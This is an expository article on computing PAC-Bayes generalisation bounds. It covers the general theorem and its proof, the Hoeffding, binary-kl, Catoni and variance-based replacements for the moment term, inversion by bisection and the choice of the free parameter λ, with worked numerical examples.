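# Computing PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds: why the exact bound is often out of reach and what is computed in its place

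## What a PAC-Bayes bound says and which parts of it cannot be computed

A PAC-Bayes bound is a result of statistical learning theory, which studies how well a rule learned from a limited set of examples will do on new ones. It is an upper limit on an average error, and it holds except with a small probability that the user fixes in advance. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Bayes" refers to the bound's two probability distributions, which borrow the names prior and posterior from Bayesian statistics. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between using a bound to certify a predictor that some other method has produced and using it to search for the predictor that makes the bound smallest. Both uses require computing the bound, but its general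 form contains terms that nobody can evaluate.

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published the first analysis of this kind in 1997. David McAllester proved the first bounds in the current style in 1998, for finite or countable collections of predictors, and extended them to arbitrary collections in 1999. Olivier Catoni then developed much of the technique in a series of works leading to his monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). The general theorem below is a close variant of one of his results.

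### True risk, empirical risk and the cost of choosing

A predictor h is a rule that takes an input, such as an image, and returns an output, such as a label. A loss function scores the output against the correct answer. Classification usually uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and regression often uses the squared difference. Each example consists of an input and its correct output, and comes from an unknown probability distribution. The true risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example from this distribution. The empirical risk r(h) is the average loss of h on the n examples in the sample, so anyone with the sample can compute it.

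For a predictor fixed before the sample arrives, r(h) is a fair estimate of R(h): too low on some samples, too high on others, right on average. It is also unlikely to be far off. If the examples are independent and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The confidence parameter δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039.

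The estimate is no longer fair once the sample has been used to choose the predictor. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, explains this with an analogy to archers. A selector asks each of many archers for one trial shot and sends the one with the best shot to a competition. Any poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bull's eye, so if there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably be chosen by luck. The archers correspond to predictors and the trial shot to the sample. The predictor with the lowest empirical risk owes its score partly to luck, so it tends to do worse on new examples.

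When there are only M predictors to choose from, the union bound restores the guarantee. The probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so it is enough to let the bound for each predictor fail with probability δ/M, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(M/δ). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, where the best classifier errs on 26% of the examples. The margin grows only from 0.039 to 0.062, and the true risk is at most 0.322 with probability 95%.

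The penalty is no longer small for a neural network. Alquier's second example has images of 100 by 100 pixels and a network with 100 hidden units whose weights can only be +1 or −1. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks. If one of them classifies all 10,000 images in the sample correctly, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 5.9 on its error rate. (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not follow from the formula.) Both values exceed 1, the largest possible error rate, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is no better than what one knows without data. If the weights can take any real value, M is infinite and there is no bound of this form.

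### Priors, posteriors and the distance between them

PAC-Bayes theory avoids counting predictors by having the learner output a probability distribution ρ over predictors, called the posterior, instead of a single predictor. The learner then makes predictions with a randomised predictor, which is drawn from ρ. R(ρ) and r(ρ) denote the averages of R(h) and r(h) when h is drawn from ρ. The bound gives an upper limit on R(ρ).

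The penalty for learning from the data now depends on how far ρ is from a reference distribution π, the prior, which the user chooses without looking at the sample used in the bound. The terms "prior" and "posterior" have looser meanings here than in Bayesian statistics. Van Erven (2014) points out in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* that a PAC-Bayes prior need not express anyone's beliefs. The posterior ρ can be any distribution, whether or not it comes from Bayes' rule.

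The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(ρ‖π), which is the average, under ρ, of the logarithm of the density ratio of ρ to π. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if ρ gives weight to predictors to which π gives none. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over M predictors and the posterior puts all its weight on one, the divergence is ln M, the same term that the union bound produced. Van Erven describes PAC-Bayes as a continuous version of the union bound. Over a continuous set of predictors, a posterior concentrated on a single point has infinite divergence from any smooth prior, so the learner has to keep some randomness.

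For predictors with d real parameters the usual choice is a pair of Gaussians, because the divergence then has a closed formula. If the prior has mean zero and variance σ² in every direction, and the posterior has mean m and variance s² in every direction, then

KL(ρ‖π) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1).

The first term is the price of moving the centre and the second the price of narrowing the spread. If the posterior has a full covariance matrix Σ, the formula becomes

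KL(ρ‖π) = ½·(tr(Σ)/σ² + ‖m‖²/σ² − d + d·ln σ² − ln det Σ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The number of parameters matters a great deal. A posterior that leaves the centre where it was and merely halves the standard deviation pays 0.318 per parameter, so about 318,000 for a million parameters. That is the same order of magnitude as the ln M of 693,000 in the example of the binary network. Randomisation by itself does not make the price small; the posterior also has to stay close to the prior in most directions.

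### The general theorem

Fix a prior π, a confidence parameter δ and a positive number λ, the free parameter, before seeing the sample. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the following holds for all posteriors ρ at once:

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ(λ, n)) / λ.

The last quantity is the moment term, which is the logarithm of the average of exp(λ(R(h) − r(h))) over all samples of size n and over predictors h drawn from the prior. It measures how far empirical risks tend to fall below true risks across the prior, with large gaps weighted heavily. Increasing the free parameter λ reduces the weight of the KL divergence in the bound but increases the contribution of the moment term.

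Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015) proved the theorem in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, with an assumed upper limit f(λ, n) in place of Ψ. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) stated the version with Ψ itself in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* and gave a short proof in four steps.

For a given sample, the first step is to average exp(λ(R(h) − r(h))) over predictors h drawn from the prior. The exponential is large when the empirical risk r(h) is well below the true risk R(h), and small when it is well above. The average, Z, is a positive number that depends on the sample but not on the posterior.

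**Step 2: swapping the averages.** The average of Z over all samples takes the prior average first and the sample average second. Taking the sample average first makes the calculation inside the moment term simpler, because with h fixed, r(h) is the mean of n losses. The order does not affect the result, because the prior does not depend on the sample and the quantity being averaged is positive. The average of Z over samples is therefore exp(Ψ(λ, n)).

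**Step 3: the change of measure.** This step carries a statement about the prior over to every posterior. Let φ be any function of h for which the averages exist, and let A be the average of exp(φ(h)) under the prior. Build a new distribution τ by multiplying the prior's density by exp(φ(h)) and dividing by A. The logarithm of the density ratio of ρ to τ equals the logarithm of the ratio of ρ to π, minus φ(h), plus ln A. Averaging under ρ gives

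KL(ρ‖τ) = KL(ρ‖π) − φ(ρ) + ln A,

where φ(ρ) is the average of φ under ρ. A KL divergence is never negative, so φ(ρ) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln A. Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved this inequality in general form in 1975. Now take φ(h) = λ(R(h) − r(h)). Then A is Z, and

λ(R(ρ) − r(ρ)) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln Z.

**Step 4: Markov's inequality.** A positive random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Applied to Z, this gives ln Z ≤ Ψ(λ, n) + ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. Substituting this into the inequality of Step 3 and dividing by λ gives the theorem.

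Probability enters only in Step 4, through the single number Z. Step 3 is algebra and holds for every ρ on every sample. So if the sample is a good one, the bound holds for all posteriors at once, and a user can try a thousand of them and keep the best without further correction. The wording of the theorem should reflect this. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) puts "for every posterior" outside the probability statement. Read literally, this is a weaker claim about one posterior at a time, but the proof gives the stronger one. Rivasplata and colleagues prefer to state their results for one fixed rule that maps each sample to a posterior, arguing that the usual wording hides the posterior's dependence on the data.

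The swap in Step 2 relies on the prior not depending on the sample. Suppose instead that the prior and the posterior both put all their weight on whichever predictor has the lowest empirical risk. The KL divergence is then zero, so a bound that kept the old value of Ψ would include no penalty for using the sample to select the predictor. Rivasplata and colleagues show that the rest of the proof still holds for a prior that depends on the sample, provided one uses the true average of Z. That average can no longer be calculated in the convenient way, so another argument has to bound it. They bound it for a particular prior by showing that the prior changes little when one example changes.

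The proof also does not assume a bounded loss or independent examples. Shalaeva and colleagues use this to treat time series, where each observation depends on earlier ones. Finding a value for Ψ, however, requires both assumptions.

The guarantee is for the average risk R(ρ), and a single network drawn from ρ can do worse than the average. Alquier proves a companion bound for a single draw. It replaces the KL divergence with the logarithm of the density ratio at the drawn predictor, and its probability 1 − δ covers both the sample and the draw. If the loss is convex, as the squared loss is, the original bound also covers the predictor that averages outputs over ρ, because its risk is at most R(ρ).

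### Four obstacles to a number

The right-hand side of an empirical bound can be computed from the sample, while that of an oracle bound contains quantities that depend on the unknown data distribution. An empirical bound gives a certificate such as "the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99". Alquier notes that such a certificate doesn't show whether 0.12 is the best that the set of predictors can do, or whether more data would improve it. The oracle bounds in Alquier's tutorial address this by comparing the learner with the best achievable risk, but they yield no number because that risk depends on the unknown distribution. The general theorem contains Ψ, so as it stands it is an oracle bound. Turning it into an empirical bound requires dealing with Ψ first, and then with three further difficulties.

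The moment term is unknown in the strict sense. For the 0–1 loss and independent examples one can write it out. The number of errors that h makes on the sample follows a binomial distribution, and the average over samples in Ψ, for a fixed h with true risk R, is exactly

( exp(λR/n) · (1 − R + R·exp(−λ/n)) )ⁿ.

Evaluating Ψ therefore requires the true risk of every predictor to which the prior gives weight, and true risk is what the bound is supposed to limit. For example, with n = 1,000 and λ = 100, if all predictors under the prior have the same true risk, Ψ is 1.25 when that risk is 0.5, 0.44 when it is 0.1, and 0.05 when it is 0.01. The sample cannot determine exactly which value applies, however much computation is used. With an assumption about the data, however, one can prove an upper limit on Ψ that holds for any distribution satisfying it. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and the examples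 are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives the limit λ²/(8n), which is also 1.25 here.

The best value of the free parameter λ depends on the data. With Hoeffding's limit in place of Ψ, the margin between R(ρ) and r(ρ) is (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n), and calculus gives the λ that minimises it. But that λ depends on the KL divergence, which depends on the posterior, which depends on the sample. Suppose a user with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 expects a divergence of 4.6 and fixes λ = 247, the best value for that divergence. If the divergence turns out to be 50, the margin is 0.245, whereas λ = 651 would have given 0.163. The better λ is easy to compute, but the theorem holds only for a λ fixed beforehand, so it doesn't cover one chosen from the data. Van Erven and Alquier both solve this with a union bound over a grid of candidate values, which loosens the bound slightly.

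The other two obstacles are due to limited computing time. The quantities involved depend only on the sample, the prior and λ, so a computer with unlimited time could calculate them exactly.

One part that often cannot be computed is the normalising constant of the best posterior. For fixed λ, the distribution that minimises the bound is the Gibbs posterior, whose density is the prior's times exp(−λr(h)), divided by a constant that makes the total weight 1. Shalaeva and colleagues observe that finding the Gibbs posterior does not require Ψ, because Ψ is the same for every posterior. The normalising constant is the average of exp(−λr(h)) over the prior. For the binary network above, that is a sum of 2^1,000,100 terms, each easy to compute. With real-valued weights, it is an integral with as many dimensions as there are weights. Closed formulas exist in a few cases, such as linear regression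 with squared loss and a Gaussian prior. In other cases, Alquier and colleagues call the Gibbs posterior intractable and add that sampling from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the set of predictors, is often too slow for large datasets. Without the constant, we cannot write down the density, so we cannot compute the KL divergence from its definition.

The usual response is to use a simpler posterior, such as a Gaussian. The theorem holds for every ρ, so a poor posterior makes the bound larger but does not invalidate it. By contrast, a limit on Ψ that rests on a false assumption about the data can make the reported number wrong.

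Even with a Gaussian posterior ρ, the empirical risk r(ρ) of a neural network has no closed formula. It is the average of r(h) over all parameter settings, weighted by ρ. One can estimate it by drawing parameters from ρ, computing r(h) on all n examples for each draw, and taking the mean. This estimate may fall below r(ρ), which could make the final figure lower than the true bound. The user therefore has to add a margin for sampling error and set aside part of δ for the chance that the margin fails. With 1,000 independent draws, a loss between 0 and 1, and a failure probability of 0.01 set aside for this step, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.048. Halving the margin takes four times as many draws, each with a full pass through the sample.

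## Replacing the moment term when the loss is bounded

When the examples are independent and every loss lies between 0 and a known number C, an upper limit that holds for every data distribution can replace the moment term Ψ. For the 0–1 loss, C is 1. The squared error has a finite C only when predictions and correct answers both stay within a known range.

The moment term can be replaced in several ways, and the choice strongly affects the bound. Suppose a posterior errs on 2% of 10,000 examples, its KL divergence from the prior is 200, and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound of 0.121 on the true risk at best, while a method based on the binary kl divergence gives 0.063.

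### Hoeffding's inequality

For a fixed predictor h, the gap R(h) − r(h) is the mean of the n terms R(h) − ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss of h on example i. So exp(λ(R(h) − r(h))) is the product of the n factors exp(t(R(h) − ℓᵢ)), with t = λ/n. The examples are independent, so the average of this product over samples equals the product of the factors' averages, and bounding one factor's average is enough.

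Write Z for R(h) − ℓᵢ. It has mean zero and lies in an interval [a, b] of length C. Hoeffding's lemma is the statement that the average of exp(tZ) is at most exp(t²C²/8). Seldin proves it in two moves. The exponential curve lies below the straight line that joins its values at a and b, so replacing the curve with the line can only raise the average. The result is what one would get if Z took only the values a and b, with weight p = −a/C on b. Its logarithm is

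φ(u) = −pu + ln(1 − p + p·exp(u)), with u = tC.

The function φ and its slope are both zero at u = 0. Its second derivative has the form x(1 − x) for some x between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds ¼. Taylor's theorem then gives φ(u) ≤ u²/8, which equals t²C²/8.

Multiplying n such factors with t = λ/n gives exp(λ²C²/(8n)). The limit is the same for every predictor and every data distribution, so averaging over the prior leaves it unchanged:

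Ψ(λ, n) ≤ λ²C²/(8n).

Putting this into the general theorem gives a bound that Alquier takes, in essence, from a preprint by Catoni. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors at once,

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λC²/(8n).

In the example, KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) is 203.0. The λ that minimises the right-hand side is √(8 × 10,000 × 203.0), or about 4,030. The last two terms are then 0.0504 each, so the margin is 0.1007 and the bound is 0.1207. This is the best case, since the user has to fix λ before seeing the data. At the best λ, the margin is proportional to C, so it would be 1.007 if the loss ranged up to 10.

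The ¼ in the proof is the largest variance that a quantity between 0 and 1 can have, which is the variance of a fair coin flip. Hoeffding's limit is therefore loose whenever the losses vary less than fair coin flips. A predictor with a true risk of 0.062 under the 0–1 loss has a loss variance of only 0.058. At λ = 4,030 its exact moment term is 42, while Hoeffding's limit is 203.

### Measuring the gap with the binary kl divergence

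A difference of 0.03 between empirical and true risk means different things at different error rates. A predictor with a true risk of 0.53 will quite easily show 0.50 on a sample, but one with a true risk of 0.05 will show 0.02 much less often. The binary kl divergence takes this into account. It is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with probability q of heads and the other with probability p:

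kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If a predictor's true risk is p, the probability that its empirical risk on n examples is exactly q is at most exp(−n·kl(q‖p)). For the same gap of 0.03 between q and p, kl(0.50‖0.53) is 0.0018 and kl(0.02‖0.05) is 0.0121.

John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved a PAC-Bayes bound that uses this measure, and Andreas Maurer sharpened it in 2004. The proof follows the four steps of the general theorem, but the change of measure uses φ(h) = n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) instead of λ(R(h) − r(h)), so there is no λ. The proof then needs an upper bound on the average of exp(n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))) over samples.

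For the 0–1 loss one can calculate this average exactly. With true risk R, the probability of k errors on n examples is

(n choose k)·Rᵏ·(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

When k errors occur, the exponential equals

(k/n)ᵏ·(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (Rᵏ·(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ).

In the product of the two, the factors that contain R cancel. For any R strictly between 0 and 1 the average is therefore

the sum over k from 0 to n of (n choose k)·(k/n)ᵏ·(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

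which depends on n and nothing else. (If R is 0 or 1, the average is 1.) So the unknown distribution drops out through plain algebra, with no need for a worst case like Hoeffding's.

Each term of the sum is a probability, so the sum is at most n + 1. Stirling's approximation to the factorial shows that the sum grows only like √(πn/2), and Maurer's tighter limit is 2√n. Seldin also gives a lower limit of √n, so the sum does grow with n. For n = 10,000 the sum is about 126 and Maurer's limit is 200. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) uses 2 + √(2n), which is 143. The choice of limit hardly matters, because the bound includes only its logarithm divided by n. In this example, the choice changes the result by less than 0.0001.

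Convexity of kl finishes the proof, since the kl divergence between the averages r(ρ) and R(ρ) is at most the average of the kl divergences. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors at once,

kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ B, where B = (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The bound also holds for losses between 0 and 1, because Maurer showed that replacing each loss with a coin flip of the same mean cannot lower the average of a convex function such as this exponential. If the loss ranges from 0 to C, the user divides it by C before computing the bound and multiplies the result by C afterwards. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) rescales in this way, using losses weighted to correct for differences between the training data and the data seen in use.

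The loss in the bound can differ from the loss used to construct the posterior. In its experiments, *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) defines the Gibbs posterior with one loss and uses the kl bound to certify the posterior's 0–1 error.

### Inverting the kl divergence by bisection

The kl inequality limits R(ρ) only indirectly, so the bound to report is the largest p for which kl(r(ρ)‖p) is at most B, called the upper inverse of kl. It has no closed formula, but it is easy to find numerically because kl(r(ρ)‖p) rises continuously from 0 to infinity as p increases from r(ρ) to 1, and so crosses B exactly once.

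In the example, ln(2√n/δ) is ln 4,000 = 8.29, so B = 208.29/10,000 = 0.02083. The search starts with the interval from 0.02 to 1. At the midpoint, 0.51, the divergence is 0.61, far above B, so the answer lies below 0.51. The next three midpoints, 0.265, 0.1425 and 0.0813, are also too high. The fifth, 0.0506, gives a divergence of 0.0125, which is below B, so the answer lies between 0.0506 and 0.0813. After twenty halvings, the interval is less than a millionth wide, and the result is 0.0627. Reporting the upper end of the last interval ensures that rounding cannot make the bound too small.

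Alquier prints the definition of the inverse with the two arguments swapped. A program that follows the printed version would return 0.0546 here, which the theorem does not support.

Suppose a predictor's true risk is 0.1207, the upper bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives in this example. Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−203) that this predictor errs on 2% of the sample or less, whereas the kl bound gives at most about exp(−703). The kl bound is much tighter here because it rules out, by a wide margin, a true risk that Hoeffding's inequality can't exclude.

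The kl bound's advantage over Hoeffding's depends on the error rate. With the same n, KL divergence and δ, an empirical error of zero gives 0.021 by the kl bound and 0.101 by Hoeffding's at its best λ. At an empirical error of 0.1, the kl bound gives 0.172 and Hoeffding's gives 0.201. At 0.5 both round to 0.601, but Hoeffding's is lower by 0.0003, because its limit on the moment term is tightest for a fair coin and the kl bound contains the extra ln(2√n). When the empirical error is zero, the kl bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas Hoeffding's shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

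### Closed formulas derived from the kl bound

Many published PAC-Bayes bounds come from the kl bound by replacing kl with a simpler, smaller expression. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², gives a bound in the style of McAllester's. Sharper inequalities give the other bounds in the table, where r stands for r(ρ) and each value is for the running example.

| Formula for the upper limit on R(ρ) | Value |
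|---|---|
| r + √(B/2), from Pinsker's inequality | 0.1221 |
| r + √(2rB) + 2B, Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013) | 0.0905 |
| Smallest value over t in (0, 2) of r/(1 − t/2) + B/(t(1 − t/2)), Thiemann, Igel, Wintenberger and Seldin (2017) | 0.0764 |
| r + B + √(2rB), Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | 0.0697 |
| Smallest value over γ > 1 of γ·ln(γ/(γ − 1))·r + γB, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | 0.0641 |
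| Upper inverse of kl, by bisection | 0.0627 |

A correct relaxation never gives a smaller value than the exact inverse, so a smaller value reveals an error. Alquier prints the second formula with 2n where it should have n, and in the example that version gives 0.0612, which is less than the exact inverse.

Bisection takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to report a relaxed value. The closed formulas are useful for finding a posterior. The exact kl bound is not convex in ρ, which makes it awkward to minimise. The formula with t is convex in ρ for fixed t and convex in t for fixed ρ, so Seldin minimises it by alternating between the two. Each update has an explicit solution, and the bound decreases at every round, although it may not reach the global minimum. The user can then insert the resulting posterior into the exact kl bound without correction.

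### Catoni's exact form

Catoni's 2007 monograph contains a bound for the 0–1 loss that keeps λ but involves no worst case. By the binomial formula given earlier for Ψ, the average of exp(−λr(h)) over samples, for a predictor with true risk R, is (1 − R(1 − exp(−λ/n)))ⁿ. So take

φ(h) = −n·ln(1 − R(h)(1 − exp(−λ/n))) − λr(h)

in the change of measure. The first part of φ cancels the average of the second, and the average of exp(φ(h)) over samples is exactly 1, whatever R is. Markov's inequality then contributes only ln(1/δ). Convexity allows the step from single predictors to the posterior, and solving for R(ρ) gives

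R(ρ) ≤ (1 − exp(−λr(ρ)/n − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n)) / (1 − exp(−λ/n)).

For other losses between 0 and 1, the average is at most 1 by the same coin-flip argument, so the bound still holds.

In the running example, Hoeffding's bound is smallest at λ = 4,030, where it gives 0.121 and this formula gives 0.084. This formula is smallest at a much larger λ, about 11,750, where it gives 0.0620. Hoeffding's bound gives 0.184 there, because its limit on the moment term grows with λ² and far exceeds the exact value when λ is large and errors are rare.

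Catoni's 0.0620 is slightly better than the kl bound's 0.0627, and the reason lies in how the two are related. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues apply the change-of-measure formula to a pair of coin flips and find that kl(q‖p) is the largest value, over all λ, of

−ln(1 − p(1 − exp(−λ/n))) − λq/n.

This is Catoni's expression divided by n. The kl bound is therefore Catoni's bound for every λ simultaneously, with ln(1/δ) replaced by ln(2√n/δ). In the example, the replacement adds 5.3 to a numerator of 203, but it lets the user pick λ after seeing the data. Catoni's original bound avoids the extra term but requires fixing λ in advance. Any λ between about 10,000 and 14,000 would have given less than 0.0627, so a good guess tightens the bound a little, while a bad guess loosens it by much more.

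Catoni's bound also has a simpler, linear version, which follows from 1 − exp(−x) ≤ x:

R(ρ) ≤ (λr(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (n(1 − exp(−λ/n))).

At λ = 11,750 it gives 0.0634. (Alquier's printed version has exp(λ/n) in the denominator, which would make the bound negative.)

### Replacements that use the variance

With the 0–1 loss, the true risk R fixes the variance at R(1 − R), and the kl bound already uses this. Other bounded losses can vary much less than a coin flip with the same mean. Suppose a grader gives each answer a loss of 0, ½ or 1, and a posterior's losses are ½ on 96% of 10,000 examples, 0 on 2% and 1 on 2%. The mean is 0.5 and the variance only 0.01. With a KL divergence of 200 and δ = 0.05 as before, the kl bound gives 0.601, because its proof replaces the losses with fair coin flips. Hoeffding's bound also gives 0.601.

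Bernstein's inequality includes the variance. For a mean-zero quantity Z with variance v that never exceeds C, the average of exp(tZ) is at most exp(t²v/(2(1 − tC/3))) for t between 0 and 3/C. Each predictor has its own variance v(h). If one puts the corresponding term into φ(h), the bound contains V(ρ), the average variance under the posterior:

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λV(ρ)/(2n(1 − λC/(3n))).

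Apart from the factor in the last denominator, this is Hoeffding's bound with V(ρ) in place of C²/4. If we knew that V(ρ) was 0.01 in the grading example, the best λ would give 0.527. But the variance, like the risk, depends on the unknown distribution, so Bernstein's bound is an oracle bound.

One option is to use a known upper limit on the variance, but that limit may be loose. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) compares bounds for problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. The existing bounds on the total shortfall in reward over time were all loose, which the paper attributes to loose upper limits on the variance of the reward estimates.

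The other way is to estimate the variance from the sample. For a single predictor with losses between 0 and 1, the empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil (2009) gives the upper limit

r + √(2v̂·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where v̂ is the sample variance. The 2 inside the logarithm is there because δ now has to cover two possible failures, one in the estimate of the variance and one in the estimate of the mean. The last term is about seven times as large as its counterpart in Bernstein's inequality with a known variance. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) shows that this term alone can exceed Hoeffding's whole margin, in which case the inequality is worse than Hoeffding's however small the variance. With Hoeffding's margin also computed from ln(2/δ), as in that paper, and δ = 0.05, this happens for samples of up to 42 examples.

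In a PAC-Bayes bound the KL divergence is added to the logarithm, so the last term matters at much larger sample sizes. Ilya Tolstikhin and Seldin proved a PAC-Bayes version in 2013. Its constants differ from those above, but for a KL divergence of 200, putting 200 + ln(2/δ) into the single-predictor formula gives a rough estimate. Below about 2,200 examples there would be no gain over Hoeffding. In the grading example, with 10,000 examples, the bound would be about 0.57, compared with 0.527 if the variance were known.

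The unexpected Bernstein inequality avoids the separate estimate of the variance. It uses s(ρ), the average squared loss on the sample, and for losses between 0 and 1 the same proof gives, for a t between 0 and 1 fixed in advance,

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + s(ρ)·(−ln(1 − t) − t)/t + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(tn).

The best t depends on the sample, so Seldin recommends trying the values ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, with a union bound over them. For the 2% classifier the recommended grid has five values, and t = ½ gives 0.0686. With the 0–1 loss, the squared loss equals the loss, and the formula is the linear version of Catoni's bound with t = 1 − exp(−λ/n), so it can't improve on Catoni's exact form. In the grading example the formula gives 0.621, which is worse than Hoeffding. The average squared loss there is 0.26, far above the variance of 0.01, because it also includes the squared mean. The inequality helps when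 most losses are close to zero and a few are intermediate.

For a loss with only a few possible values, the split-kl bound is often the better choice. The grading loss equals ½ times the indicator that the loss is at least ½, plus ½ times the indicator that it is 1. Each indicator is either 0 or 1, so the kl bound suits it well. The sample frequencies are 0.98 and 0.02, and applying the kl bound to each with confidence δ/2 gives upper limits of 0.9970 and 0.0628. Half their sum is 0.530, which is almost as good as Bernstein's bound with a known variance and can be computed without knowing the variance. Splitting δ among K indicators adds ln K to the numerator. A continuous loss can also be cut into segments, but the bound is then tight only if most losses fall near the cut points.

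### Which replacement to use

For the 0–1 loss, the kl bound with numerical inversion is the sensible default. It needs no λ, and it adds only the logarithm of 2√n to the complexity term in Catoni's form with a perfect λ. Hoeffding's replacement gives the simplest formula and is just as good when the error rate is near one half, but it is looser by nearly a factor of two in the running example. The variance-based bounds are worthwhile when the loss takes intermediate values and the sample is large compared with the KL divergence.

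*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several of these bounds for language models acting as safety overseers. A generalised Catoni bound was the tightest on average, and the choice of bound accounted for a measurable part of the tightness. In theory, a Catoni bound that holds for all λ equals an exactly inverted kl bound with the same constant, so the larger gains should come from avoiding relaxed formulas.

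If it is unclear in advance whether the kl bound or a variance-based bound will be smaller, a user can compute both, each with confidence parameter δ/2, and report the smaller one. Halving δ adds ln 2 to the numerator and raises the kl bound in the running example by about 0.0001.

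## Choosing the free parameter without breaking the guarantee

Hoeffding's bound and Catoni's exact form both contain the free parameter λ, and the user has to fix its value before seeing the sample. Write A for KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ). For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's form adds a margin of

A/λ + λ/(8n)

to the empirical risk. In the running example A is 203.0, and the best λ, about 4,030, gives a margin of 0.101. Simple choices do much worse. With λ = √n = 100 the margin is 2.03, so the bound is vacuous, and with λ = n = 10,000 it is 0.145.

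Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, describe the same trade-off for growing samples. If λ = n, the first term shrinks like 1/n, but the second stays at 1/8 however large the sample is. If λ = √n, both terms shrink to zero as n grows, but the first is A/√n. At the best λ, the two terms sum to √(A/(2n)), which is far smaller than A/√n when A is large.

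### Why the sample may not choose λ

The best λ, √(8nA), depends on the sample through the KL divergence. The theorem lets the user choose the posterior after seeing the data, but λ must be fixed beforehand, because the proof applies Markov's inequality to a random number Z that depends on λ but not on the posterior. Each value of λ therefore has its own set of unlucky samples on which the bound may fail.

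Suppose a user computes the bound for 14 values of λ, each with δ = 0.05, and reports the smallest result. The reported bound holds only if all 14 hold. Each fails with probability at most 0.05, but they may fail on different samples, so adding these probabilities only limits the chance of at least one failure to 0.7. For a continuous range of λ, this argument gives no limit.

Banerjee and Montúfar point out that two published bounds are incorrect because their proofs make this mistake, optimising the parameter "for free". Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues identify the papers as Hellström and Durisi (2020) and Guedj and Pujol (2021), and add that Hellström and Durisi later repaired their result with a different argument.

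Sometimes the best λ does not depend on the data. If the prior is uniform over M predictors, no posterior has a divergence above ln M, so the user can fix λ = √(8n·ln(M/δ)) in advance. For 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples this is 247, and the margin is 0.062. (In Alquier's printed formula the logarithm is in the denominator. That would give λ = 32 and a margin of 0.238.)

The restriction applies only to the λ inside the bound. The Gibbs posterior also contains a λ, which the user may tune freely on the sample, like any other feature of the posterior. So a user can build the posterior with one value of λ and compute the bound with another. According to Seldin, cross-validation usually works better for choosing the posterior's λ than minimising the bound. Alquier's reason is that when a bound is loose, the λ that minimises it probably won't produce a good predictor.

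### The union bound over a grid

The standard solution is to fix a list of L candidates before seeing the sample and apply the theorem to each with confidence parameter δ/L. By the union bound, the probability that any of the L bounds fails is at most L·(δ/L) = δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, for all posteriors and all L candidates at once,

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(L/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

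The user may now choose the posterior and the candidate λ together and report the λ that gives the smallest bound. Alquier proves the same result with a single use of Markov's inequality. He adds up the L random quantities, one for each λ, and uses the fact that the largest is at most the sum.

If the candidate values of λ are the 14 powers of two from 1 to 8,192, the logarithm rises from ln(1/0.05) = 3.00 to ln(14/0.05) = 5.63. The margin is 0.1260 at λ = 2,048, 0.1014 at 4,096 and 0.1275 at 8,192. The user reports the smallest, 0.1014, which is only 0.0007 more than the margin at a perfectly guessed λ.

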